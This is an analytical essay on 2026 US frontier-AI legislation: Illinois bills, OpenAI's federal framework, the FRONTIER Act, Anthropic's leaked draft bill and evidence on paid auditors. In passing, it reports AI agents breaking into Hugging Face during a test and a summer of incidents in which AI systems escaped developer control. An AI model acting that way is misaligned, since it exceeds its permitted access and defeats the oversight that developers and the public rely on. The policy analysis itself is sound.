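Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, says in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) that the law usually ignores a company's state of mind when its activities are highly dangerous. Under SB 3444, state of mind would have been decisive. That would also have given developers a reason to avoid learning about their models' dangers, because courts usually call conduct reckless only if the defendant knew of a serious danger and went ahead anyway. A company that tested a model thoroughly, found warning signs and released it would risk losing its protection, while a company that ran weak tests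 and found nothing would probably keep it. Under ordinary negligence law, failing to run an obvious test can itself make a company liable.

### What a published report shows

Publication has some value because outsiders can criticize a company's danger thresholds and compare its promises with its later behaviour. Managers will also find it harder to move a published threshold when a profitable release is at stake.

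SB 3444 required the transparency report to summarise the results of the developer's tests and the steps it took to address any risks, but set no minimum standard for either. A developer could report alarming results and a feeble response and still satisfy the condition. Few companies would publish something so damaging. They would be more likely to write a vague summary, which nobody outside the company would check against the underlying tests.

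A developer had to follow its protocol only until it released the model. The protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor for critical harm after release, but carrying out that monitoring was not a condition of the liability protection. A company could stop monitoring a month after release and lose its protection only if a court found that stopping was reckless.

A developer that had written a similar protocol could have skipped much of this by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements for AI models, or by signing an agreement that let a federal agency evaluate its models and publish information about those already released. The agency would not have had to conclude that the models were safe. Developers would have had to certify such agreements to the state's attorney general. A false certificate would have violated the act, but the bill contained no penalty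 for violations.

Complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework would also have counted toward the shield. California's law had been in force since January 2026, and OpenAI was among the developers already letting CAISI test models before release. If a court accepted either arrangement, a large developer would have gained the shield for things it was already doing.

### OpenAI's change of position

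*OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) was among the April reports of the company's support for the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's Global Affairs team had testified for it, arguing that inconsistent state rules "could create friction without meaningfully improving safety". A spokesperson said that the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state and local government relations called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90% of the people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question's wording probably raised that figure, but few bills could survive opposition close to that level.

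In May Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it helped move states towards a common national standard, and that "some took" the company's silence on the safe harbor as an endorsement. Miller (2026), in *It's just a bill*, reprints her testimony from the newsletter Transformer. In *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, Transformer suggested that the company may have "seen which way the wind is blowing".

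Her explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill. Under SB 3444, publishing a protocol or a report was only a way to earn the shield, so without the shield developers would have had almost no duties. It is difficult to see what else in the bill OpenAI could have been supporting. A more charitable account is that the company expected legislators to rewrite the bill. Cunningham, its sponsor, said in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief, and OpenAI told Politico that month that it would accept penalties like those in California and New York. The Senate committee extended its deadline for the bill three times before the bill went back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 without a recorded vote.

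By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed a stronger Illinois bill, SB 315. The House passed it on May 27 (Perlo 2026, *Illinois Legislature passes historic AI bill that would require third-party safety audits*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

| | SB 3444 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety plan | A condition of the shield | A legal duty |
| Outside check | None required | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
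| Developers covered | Those above a threshold of computing power or cost | Large developers, with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Existing negligence claims | Removed for catastrophes | Left alone |
| Enforcement | No penalty in the bill | State officials, with no new right for individuals to sue |

The audits are SB 315's main advance on the laws in California and New York. New York's original bill included audits, but legislators dropped them after the industry objected. Most of SB 315 takes effect in January 2027 and the audits start a year later, a delay that MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes as time to build the necessary expertise. The attorney general will enforce the law, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* also lists the state's emergency management and homeland security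 agency as an enforcer.

The best evidence that OpenAI sincerely supports outside checks is that it backed SB 315, a bill that requires audits and gives the company neither preemption nor a liability shield. The evidence is weaker because OpenAI backed the bill only after the public reaction to SB 3444, and because the audits are still a year away, which gives Congress time to override them.

### The June 2026 framework

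OpenAI's federal proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), is dated June 2, 2026. The company announced it on its website the next day in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states try out safety laws first, Congress then adopts what those laws have in common, and the federal law replaces the state laws.

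Developers would have to evaluate their models for severe risks, publish safety frameworks, hire an independent auditor every year, protect unreleased model weights and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. They would also have to report serious incidents involving "deployed models". That duty might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face a few weeks later, because OpenAI's agents were taking an internal test at the time. Liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors". Congress would preempt state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks", but states would keep control of matters such as youth protection, electricity and AI education.

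The proposal goes further than state law by requiring the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. The requirement would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and a developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

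In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision analysis for the research group Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) observes that this deadline binds developers least when the centre is busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. Another weakness is that the wording excuses developers when CAISI is late because of staffing, hardware "or other constraints", without excluding delays that the developer caused. A company could therefore benefit from answering the centre's questions slowly.

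There are reasons to deny CAISI a veto. Khan accepts that preventing a single government censor from blocking a company's product is a legitimate aim. A centre with a $10 million budget could also be slow enough to delay good products. Public findings would still put some pressure on developers, because a company that released a model against CAISI's published advice would have trouble claiming later that it had not known of the danger. Khan replies that lawsuits and disclosure come too late for the worst cases, because neither can undo a catastrophe.

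### Preemption before the replacement works

Khan's main objection is that preemption could free developers from state laws before federal rules could bind them. Congress can preempt state law in a sentence, but the federal system meant to replace it needs evaluation methods, qualified auditors and agreed definitions. Most of these don't exist yet, and she expects developing them to take years.

OpenAI doesn't make clear when preemption would begin. It says that Congress should preempt state law "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", which could mean after CAISI is up and running or merely after the president signs the bill. The proposal makes compulsory evaluations wait until CAISI is ready but doesn't attach the same condition to preemption.

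The gap would be partial. Khan thinks Congress could set up the publication rules quickly, because companies and states have already produced models for them, and whistleblower protection also has well-tested precedents. The audits are more vulnerable. If Congress preempted SB 315 during 2027 and delayed federal audits until common standards existed, the first Illinois audit would never happen, and developers might go several years without one.

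Settling definitions could also cause delays. The proposal doesn't define "severe risk", although the term determines what developers must evaluate and which complaints whistleblowers can safely make. Khan compares this with a 2022 federal law that requires companies to report cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Four years later, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

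Khan is also concerned about who would design the measurements. OpenAI wants CAISI to track recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI development, which has no agreed measure. CAISI would develop the methods with the developers and rely partly on their data. Whoever designs the measurement largely decides which models count as dangerous, so Khan argues that a neutral law resting on the industry's benchmarks would be "in effect, an industry regime". She accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, and the proposal does give it formal responsibility for the methods. She recommends publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final wording to the public body.

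Khan also doubts that the auditors would be independent, since the companies they audit would hire and pay them. She says there are only about five frontier developers, so the government could do the assessments itself instead of certifying a new industry of private auditors. That would remove the conflict of interest, but CAISI would have to compete with the developers for staff.

### OpenAI's reasons

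Lehane (2026) gave the company's fullest defence in July, arguing in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that a patchwork of state laws would be hard for regulators to enforce, confuse consumers and take money from safety work, especially at small companies. He also wanted hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure to get advanced models quickly so that they could defend themselves against attacks, and conflicting rules might delay that.

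This argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Lehane himself praised California, New York and Illinois for adopting matching rules that amount to a national standard in practice. Those rules apply to large developers, so they cost start-ups little. If the states already agree, preemption would remove less duplication than he implies. He replies that the agreement may not last, because legislators add provisions to win votes and each addition makes the laws diverge. That could happen, but a state might also diverge because it had noticed a new danger.

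Lehane is more convincing on national security. He said states shouldn't be making national security decisions for the whole country, and they lack the classified information and technical staff to judge whether a model could help build a weapon. This is a good reason for federal testing but a weaker one for overriding state rules on publication and audits, which don't depend on secret information and could operate alongside federal tests.

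Lehane also wanted a national law to be the basis for the US-led international system that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed. He hoped that federal testing would prevent harm instead of "relying primarily on accountability afterward". Prevention is better, but under OpenAI's own proposal the testers couldn't stop a release, so holding the company accountable afterwards would still matter a lot.

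In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. This was a large change from the "purely voluntary" partnership of 2025, although the June framework already contained compulsory duties.

### The five questions on each offer

| Question | March 2025 submission | SB 3444 | June 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would exist without the deal? | Future state laws, and probably some voluntary testing | Negligence suits and California's publication law | Laws in California and New York, and soon in Illinois |
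| Would a careless developer offer the same? | Yes, since it could limit its cooperation | Yes, since publishing costs little | Less readily, because of the audits and published findings |
| Who concedes first? | Possibly the companies, since preemption needed an act of Congress | The public | Unclear |
| Can outsiders check? | Only federal officials, with the company's consent | No | Partly, through CAISI and auditors hired by the developer |
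| What happens automatically on failure? | Nothing stated | The shield fails if the developer was reckless or broke its protocol before release | Nothing specific |

Legislators who accepted OpenAI's 2025 terms would have given up more than they needed to. In June 2026 President Trump set up voluntary testing by executive order, which gave the government much of what OpenAI had offered without preempting state law, though some companies may have cooperated in the hope that preemption would follow.

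SB 3444 favoured the public in one respect, since the act, including its shield, would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers. People harmed after that could have sued for negligence again, unless the federal law had its own shield. But the lapse depended on federal action, so the shield would still have covered the next release even if a protected model had killed hundreds of people.

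The June framework is a much better offer because it would add compulsory federal testing and extend audits to the whole country. Its weakness is that states would lose the power to go further, and nothing in the text restores that power if CAISI never gets the staff it needs. According to Transformer, Bullock had called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) reached a verdict similar to this one on the House draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, judging it the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful overall as written because of its sweeping preemption.

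OpenAI has already backed audits without preemption in Illinois, so legislators could ask it to support compulsory federal testing on the same terms.

They should also establish what OpenAI now means on liability. OpenAI's rejection of "blanket" safe harbours leaves room for partial ones, and a lawyer could argue that SB 3444's shield was never blanket, since it excluded reckless and intentional harm. Khan notes that the June text doesn't settle whether a company that followed the federal rules would be immune from suits or could only cite its compliance as evidence of care. If compliance were only evidence, a jury could still find that the rules were too weak for the danger the company faced.

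## Anthropic's draft federal bill of October 2026

Anthropic sent its draft bill privately to a few congressional offices, whereas OpenAI published its federal proposal. Politico obtained the draft and published it on October 16, 2026. The bill would require outside evaluators at the largest developers, a requirement that only Illinois has so far written into law. It would also override state rules on the same subjects and make the government go to court before halting a dangerous model. Safety advocates attacked the draft within a day, and by October 20 Anthropic had promised to rewrite part of it.

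### The proposals that came first

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the broader Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June as a discussion draft. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Bullock reports that Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model moved her to support the bill. The draft's 45 sections ranged from AI lessons in schools to cybersecurity. Its safety sections would have created licensed outside evaluators and given the federal testing centre $100 million a year, ten times its present budget.

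In return, the draft would have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Bullock expected courts to read that phrase broadly and thought it would almost certainly cover a Texas law against developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, even though that law has nothing to do with catastrophes. He suggested instead that strong federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reports replace only the state rules on those three subjects.

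The FRONTIER Act comes close to that swap. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on July 23, and it covers one part of the earlier draft, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. One with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need continuing assessments by a licensed evaluator.

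The second tier is enforced through evaluators' licences. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write rules on evaluators' independence, funding and methods, and could license only evaluators with an adequate plan. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had approved turned out to be poorly protected, unless the evaluator had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. According to BillTrack50, the Secretary of Commerce could also issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

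One weakness of the bill is that the Under Secretary could exempt more companies by raising its coverage thresholds, but could not lower them to include more. Another is that it relies on the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns when Bullock wrote in July.

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework in June, alongside the essay in which Amodei compared AI regulation to the FAA. In the framework, Anthropic asked for government power to block or deter dangerous releases, which went beyond current law and the bills then in Congress. Fines would rise with a company's global revenue and with repeat offences. Amodei also wanted Trump's voluntary testing scheme to become mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic opposed overriding state law unless Congress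 passed a federal law at least as strong as the framework.

### Evaluators the company may pay

The October draft would impose several duties similar to those in existing state law. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists them as testing models for serious risks, publishing safety plans, reporting publicly on new models, protecting whistleblowers and telling the Commerce Department about major safety incidents.

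Outside evaluators would register with the department and review each developer regularly. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. This would rule out a bonus for a clean report, but the evaluator would still depend on the developer for its next contract.

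Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Bullock expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. He made the same objection to Illinois's law in July, calling its audit provisions well designed but doubting that the state could police them. He also asked whether Anthropic, which presumably trusts itself to hire a good evaluator, would trust OpenAI to do so.

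Developers can pay FRONTIER's auditors too, so the important difference between the bills is that FRONTIER's auditors can lose a licence. Suppose that lenient reports win an evaluator extra business worth 10, and that one time in ten a lenient report is later found to have missed a serious danger. If the evaluator would then lose a licence worth 200, leniency has an expected cost of 20, which is more than the gain. Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would risk its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit, which may not be enough to deter leniency.

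The draft improves on FRONTIER in other ways. Bullock credited it with specifying that evaluators work on a continuing basis, which leaves no predictable gap between audits, and with giving them better access to company information. But he thought the access clause needed more work and might conflict with the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. Hashim was harsher overall but praised the provisions on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

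### Reports within 72 hours

An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had no comparable duty, and several kept quiet about MCAS.

The duty, however, covers only dangers that are both imminent and on the draft's list. An evaluator that learned managers had overruled a safety team might not have to report it, and its contract with the developer could discourage it from reporting anything the duty didn't cover. Three days is also a long time if a danger is imminent. Officials would still have to prepare a court case after receiving the report, and if the developer had published the model's weights by then, nobody could recall them.

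New York's 72-hour rule covers a different event, since it requires the developer itself to report an incident that has already happened. California allows 15 days. As lockestep1776 observes in *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, a company covered by both laws has to meet the shorter deadline, so New York has in effect set the deadline for developers in California. The newsletter uses this to argue for a national standard, on the grounds that one state's legislature is deciding for everyone. The overlap also shows that two reporting laws can be less of a burden than they appear, because a company that meets the stricter one has mostly met the other.

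### The threshold of harm

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the numbers came directly from California law. They did, but California's threshold describes the dangers that a company must plan for, and a company that crosses it has more paperwork. Under Anthropic's draft, the government may not stop a model that falls below the threshold. A figure that is reasonable for planning requirements can be far too high as a limit on the government's power to stop a model.

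The objection also applies to FRONTIER, because its emergency orders use the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. But FRONTIER's list of causes is longer, and includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an AI acting without meaningful oversight in ways that would count as murder, extortion or theft if a person did them. FRONTIER also covers a "present or impending" risk, which may be easier to show than an imminent one.

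Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading developers have disclosed came close to $1 billion in damage. That includes the July break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents' behavior alarmed people but the damage was limited. Under the draft, officials probably could not have justified halting the model responsible unless they could show that something much worse was about to follow. Cimino accepted that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" and that the national standard should be as strong as possible.

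### Persuading a judge

The draft would require the Commerce Department to petition the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to halt a model, and would bar every other federal agency, department or officer from suspending a model's development, release or internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, says the department would also need a detailed finding that no other measure could prevent the harm.

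The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. Their findings would still be evidence, but the judge would not have to give them special weight. This is hard to justify for the evaluators, because they would have spent months inside the company, while the judge might have a few days with the papers.

The court would also have to consider the harm that a halt would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objected that the bill would not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running. In practice, the judge could hardly ignore that harm, since the case could not succeed without evidence of an imminent catastrophe. But requiring the court to consider only the harm of a halt could change the outcome of a close case.

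Much would depend on how likely a disaster had to be before a judge called it imminent. If halting a model for a month would cost its developer and customers $300 million, and the feared attack would cause $3 billion in damage, a halt would on average save more than it cost whenever the chance of the attack was above 10%. A judge who took "imminent" to mean more likely than not would refuse every request where the chance was between 10% and 50%. This range would be wider for a larger catastrophe.

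Cimino said that the company wanted courts to be able to act quickly, as they can in urgent cases of workplace or chemical danger, and that the bar could not be so high that officials never used the power. In reply, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that under workplace safety law the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. The comparison therefore supports a faster process than the one critics found in the draft. He also argued that ordinary workplace dangers are a poor model for irreversible mistakes.

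### Overriding the states

The draft would override state rules on public risk disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, which make up most of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It would leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. Cimino said it would also preserve state common law on liability, so people could still sue a developer for negligence. Illinois's SB 3444 would have prevented such suits over catastrophes.

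Anthropic had endorsed Illinois's SB 315 only months earlier. Like OpenAI's June framework, the October draft could have cancelled Illinois's audits before they began. Illinois requires its auditors to have "demonstrated competence", whereas the draft would let evaluators attest to their own.

Another clause went further than FRONTIER and appeared to stop states from enforcing laws or court decrees that suspend a model to prevent a catastrophe. Calvin read this as taking away the general power of state courts to order a defendant to stop doing something dangerous. He concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to halt a frontier model than it is now. Nobody knows how willing a state court would be to halt one, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

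Preemption is also riskier when only Congress can tighten the federal rules. Hashim notes that this would be true under the draft, which never lets the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, told him that the least Congress could do in exchange for preemption was create a system "that can evolve in time". Hashim found the omission indefensible from a company whose co-founder, Jack Clark, had recently said that AI might be fully improving itself within a year.

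Cimino conceded most on preemption. He said the wording was "not precise enough", and that a new version would make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a developer is able to shut a model down. He said the bill included preemption partly because some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't restrain regulation somewhere. He listed how the rules would be updated among the criticisms he had heard, and Hashim reports that he suggested future policy proposals would address some of the remaining problems. Future proposals would be a poor substitute for rulemaking if Congress passed the preemption first.

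### Three baselines

The draft looks different depending on what a legislator compares it with.

| | State laws | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Compulsory in Illinois from 2028 | Licensed for the largest developers, with yearly audits for others | At least one qualified evaluator, under standards set by government and industry | Registered but self-certified, and possibly paid by the developer |
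| Power to write new rules | Little, though New York has some | Broad | Light at first, then adapted as models advance | Almost none |
| Power to halt a model | None in these laws, but courts keep their general powers | Emergency orders from the Commerce Secretary | Power to block or deter releases, with safeguards against misuse | Commerce must persuade a federal judge |
| Effect on state law | States can go further | Overrides rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | Override only for a federal law at least as strong | Overrides the same rules and stops states suspending models |

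There is a reasonable case for the draft over existing state law. It would require outside evaluation of companies that California and New York allow to decide for themselves whether to have it, and it would add federal security rules. Bullock called it "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and said no other leading developer had proposed as much. But Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, said it was weaker than existing state laws in places, including on internal use, reporting times and the types of risk covered.

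Anthropic's draft fares worse against FRONTIER. Both bills would override about the same state rules, but FRONTIER would replace them with licensed evaluators, continuing rulemaking and an emergency power. Hashim thought the timing made the difference harder to excuse, because FRONTIER was negotiated before a summer of incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control. Bullock, too, thought new bills should go further than FRONTIER.

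The most damaging comparison is with Anthropic's June framework, because the company chose that standard itself. Bores, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that by Anthropic's own rule, a bill weaker than the framework should contain no preemption. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft was aligned with the framework, and Cimino called it a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. The draft keeps some of the framework's duties but doesn't meet its condition for preemption, unless one thinks that self-certified evaluators and a hard-to-use court procedure amount to the "enforcement and regulatory authority with teeth" that the framework asked for.

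Calvin thought passing the draft would leave the public less protected than passing nothing, and Mowshowitz was unsure that it would help even if there were no other law. That seems too harsh if the draft is compared only with today's rules, since continuing evaluators with good access would be a real addition. The case against the draft depends more on the rules that states and Congress would probably have passed next without it.

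### Emergency powers and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Bullock gave the best defence of the draft's weak spots, although he didn't endorse it. He said a president who disliked a particular company could most easily abuse the powers of rulemaking and emergency shutdown, so someone who cared about safety might want to limit them. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI, read the draft similarly but less kindly, as the work of a company terrified of an executive branch that could stop it at will.

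Anthropic has reason to worry, because on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. According to Bullock, this in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on June 30 and Anthropic restored access the next day. Bullock describes the order as an improvised use of legal powers that Congress never designed for AI, with no due process for the company. A software vulnerability prompted the order, and people disagree about how serious it was, so the order may or may not have been wise.

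The episode supports requiring officials to give reasons and face a judge, but it is much weaker support for the particular limits in Anthropic's draft. Cimino said that the draft's court procedure "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls". If so, the draft would restrain the government's formal power, but the Commerce Department could still improvise a suspension of the next model, as it did with Fable 5, without using the new court procedure.

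The text can also be read as limiting export controls, since it forbids other federal agencies and officers to suspend a model. On that reading, the draft would take away the tool that the government used in June and leave it with a petition that it might rarely win. Congress would need to know which reading Anthropic intends, because the abuse argument depends on it.

Fear of the president doesn't explain the preemption clauses either. Trump doesn't control the attorneys general of California or Illinois, or their courts. A company that expected unfair treatment from the White House would have reason to prefer that several independent authorities share the power to stop a model. The company might answer that a hostile state official could be just as unfair, and that fifty of them are harder to manage than one. But that is an argument about the burden of many regulators, which Anthropic had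 already accepted in its framework until Congress passed a strong law.

Mowshowitz proposed instead that the government could halt a model at once under a formal procedure, and the company could quickly challenge the order in court. Suppose that such an order lapsed after ten days unless a judge confirmed it. The company would be better protected than it was under the June order, when Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days and no judge had to review the decision. The public would also not have to wait for a trial while a dangerous model kept running. A mistaken ten-day halt costs money and, as Mowshowitz said of the June order, can damage relations with allies and the reputation of American technology. A mistaken refusal to halt could do far more harm, some of it possibly permanent.

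Court review would still not stop every abuse. An official can threaten an order in private, and a company that depends on government goodwill may comply without going to court. Mowshowitz takes this danger seriously too. Publishing every order and requiring officials to record their requests to developers would help, but Anthropic can fairly ask Congress to solve the problem.

### Amodei's five principles

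On November 30, about four weeks after the elections, Amodei published an outline for legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier, which means tying the growth of capabilities to progress on safety.

Almost every principle would require more than the October draft does. Developers would assess a model's risks when they began to train it or use it internally, instead of waiting for its release. Government agencies or government-licensed private bodies would test the models, so evaluators could no longer simply certify themselves. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) describes embedded evaluators who would work inside companies much as bank examiners do. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build more advanced ones.

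The fifth principle is the largest change. Amodei had earlier considered capping the computing power that companies use for research into new capabilities. He now prefers to let a qualified agency block the training or use of a model that passes a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Parekh notes that this comes close to requiring a licence to train, which the government could refuse without showing imminent danger. In October, Anthropic had proposed that officials could act only if a catastrophe was imminent and a judge gave permission.

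Amodei is still concerned about abuse and wants a defined administrative process for blocking decisions, so that companies don't face arbitrary or secret ones. This process addresses the Fable 5 problem more directly than the October draft because it constrains how officials decide without making it nearly impossible for them to act.

He wrote that Congress should leave states "largely free to adopt stronger protections", and that complying with federal rules should not shield a company from lawsuits. The word "largely" allows for exceptions, which a draft bill would have to list. The outline omits many details that determine whether evaluators are independent, such as who would choose them and how they could lose a licence.

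Some critics found even this too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that scientists can't reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so judging models case by case could give companies a stamp of approval to continue dangerous work. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, said the waiting periods were too short to prevent a dramatic acceleration. Common Dreams published both criticisms, along with the reply most relevant to whether to believe Anthropic.

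Bullock called the essay very good, which he said was no surprise, since Anthropic's people had always been good at saying sensible things. He thought the company should now answer for its actions. By his count it had supported only one federal bill, which did none of what the essay describes, and he didn't believe Anthropic had written a weak bill by accident. He predicted the company would keep opposing strong laws but said he would love to be wrong.

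His reading leaves out that Anthropic backed California's disclosure law in 2025, endorsed Illinois's mandatory audits and opposed OpenAI's preferred liability shield. Those choices don't fit a company that wants as little oversight as possible, but both they and the October draft would fit one that accepts modest state rules while resisting any official who could stop it from building a model.

### What would tell the readings apart

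Anthropic may want a strong law, and its lobbyists may have drafted a poor one under pressure from a Republican Congress. Or the company may want the law it drafted and have published its November essay to make people think it wants a stronger one. The essay isn't enough to tell which is true, because a company that was only reacting to the Democrats' victory would have published something similar.

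Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to want strong rules or not. If a company that wants them would publish such an essay 95% of the time and one that doesn't would publish it 85% of the time, the essay raises the probability that the company wants strong rules only from 0.5 to 0.53. Now suppose someone else introduces a strong bill, which a company that wants strong rules would endorse 70% of the time and one that doesn't would endorse 20% of the time. Starting again from 0.5, an endorsement would raise the probability to 0.78, and a refusal would lower it to 0.27.

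Bullock proposed nearly the same test when he asked for someone to write the bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it. Trahan's plan to turn FRONTIER's preemption into a floor may give an early chance to run this test. Anthropic could reasonably ask her to add a quick court hearing after an emergency order. If it asked her to drop the emergency orders or the licensing of evaluators, it would be returning to the position in its October draft.

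A company's endorsement of a bill is weaker evidence that it accepts oversight if the bill has no chance of becoming law. Trump could veto a strong federal bill in 2027, so a company could endorse one without expecting it to take effect, which makes state bills a better test. According to Keith, Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator who objected to three-year preemption, plans to bring back his proposal for published safety protocols, incident reports and protection for employees who disclose problems. Anthropic already accepts similar duties in California, so endorsing his proposal would reveal much less than endorsing a state bill that lets officials halt a model or that licenses evaluators.

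What Anthropic says in private also matters, because the October draft became public only through a leak. Companies must name the bills they lobbied on in federal lobbying reports, but they don't have to disclose which side they took. Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by publishing the revised preemption text that Cimino promised, along with every later draft it sends to Congress. Congressional staff could then check whether its lobbyists were asking for the same things.

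## Auditors hired by the company: the White House accord and California's law

Anthropic's October draft would let a developer pay its own evaluator, and the FRONTIER Act would let developers pay their auditors. Critics of both bills assume that auditors are lenient with clients who can replace them. Four economists tested that assumption at factories in western India, where false reports are easier to catch than in AI.

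### The Gujarat trial

The Indian state of Gujarat requires plants that could pollute heavily to send its environmental regulator a yearly audit. Under the usual system, a plant picked an auditor from firms the regulator had approved and paid it an agreed fee. The auditor measured the pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water. The regulator could close a plant for serious violations or have its electricity cut off, so a dirty plant had good reason to look for an auditor who would report less pollution than it emitted.

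In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported on a two-year trial that they ran with the regulator. They chose 233 of 473 plants at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
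- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings.

The researchers also took repeat readings at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot in smoke, but the true share was 59%. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the legal limit, a pattern honest mistakes would not produce.

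Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the terms of the job mattered more than who did it. Plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. That is modest next to the differences between plants, and most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

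Gujarat's auditors had state approval throughout, but approval alone had not kept them honest. A licence deters false reports only if someone is likely to discover them, and under the old system auditors had little reason to expect a second measurement. The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together.

### Which parts would work for AI

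Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. A state or federal agency could charge each large developer a fee and use the money to pay the evaluators. This would address a problem that ordinary fee rules miss. Suppose an auditor makes $2 million a year in profit from one developer, and a harsh report lowers the chance that the developer renews the contract from 90% to 50%. The harsh report costs the auditor $800,000 in expected profit the following year, even if its fee never depended on its findings. The auditor wouldn't face this loss if the developer couldn't decide who gets next year's work.

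Random assignment is harder because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, but it could still help with a small pool. Suppose there are five developers and only three qualified firms, one of them lenient. If the developers choose, all five can hire the lenient firm. If an agency draws lots, on average fewer than two will get it. The developers could fairly object that an evaluator who moves between rivals carries secrets between them, and that some evaluators know their systems much better than others. An agency could let a developer reject one firm for a stated reason, though this would shrink an already small pool.

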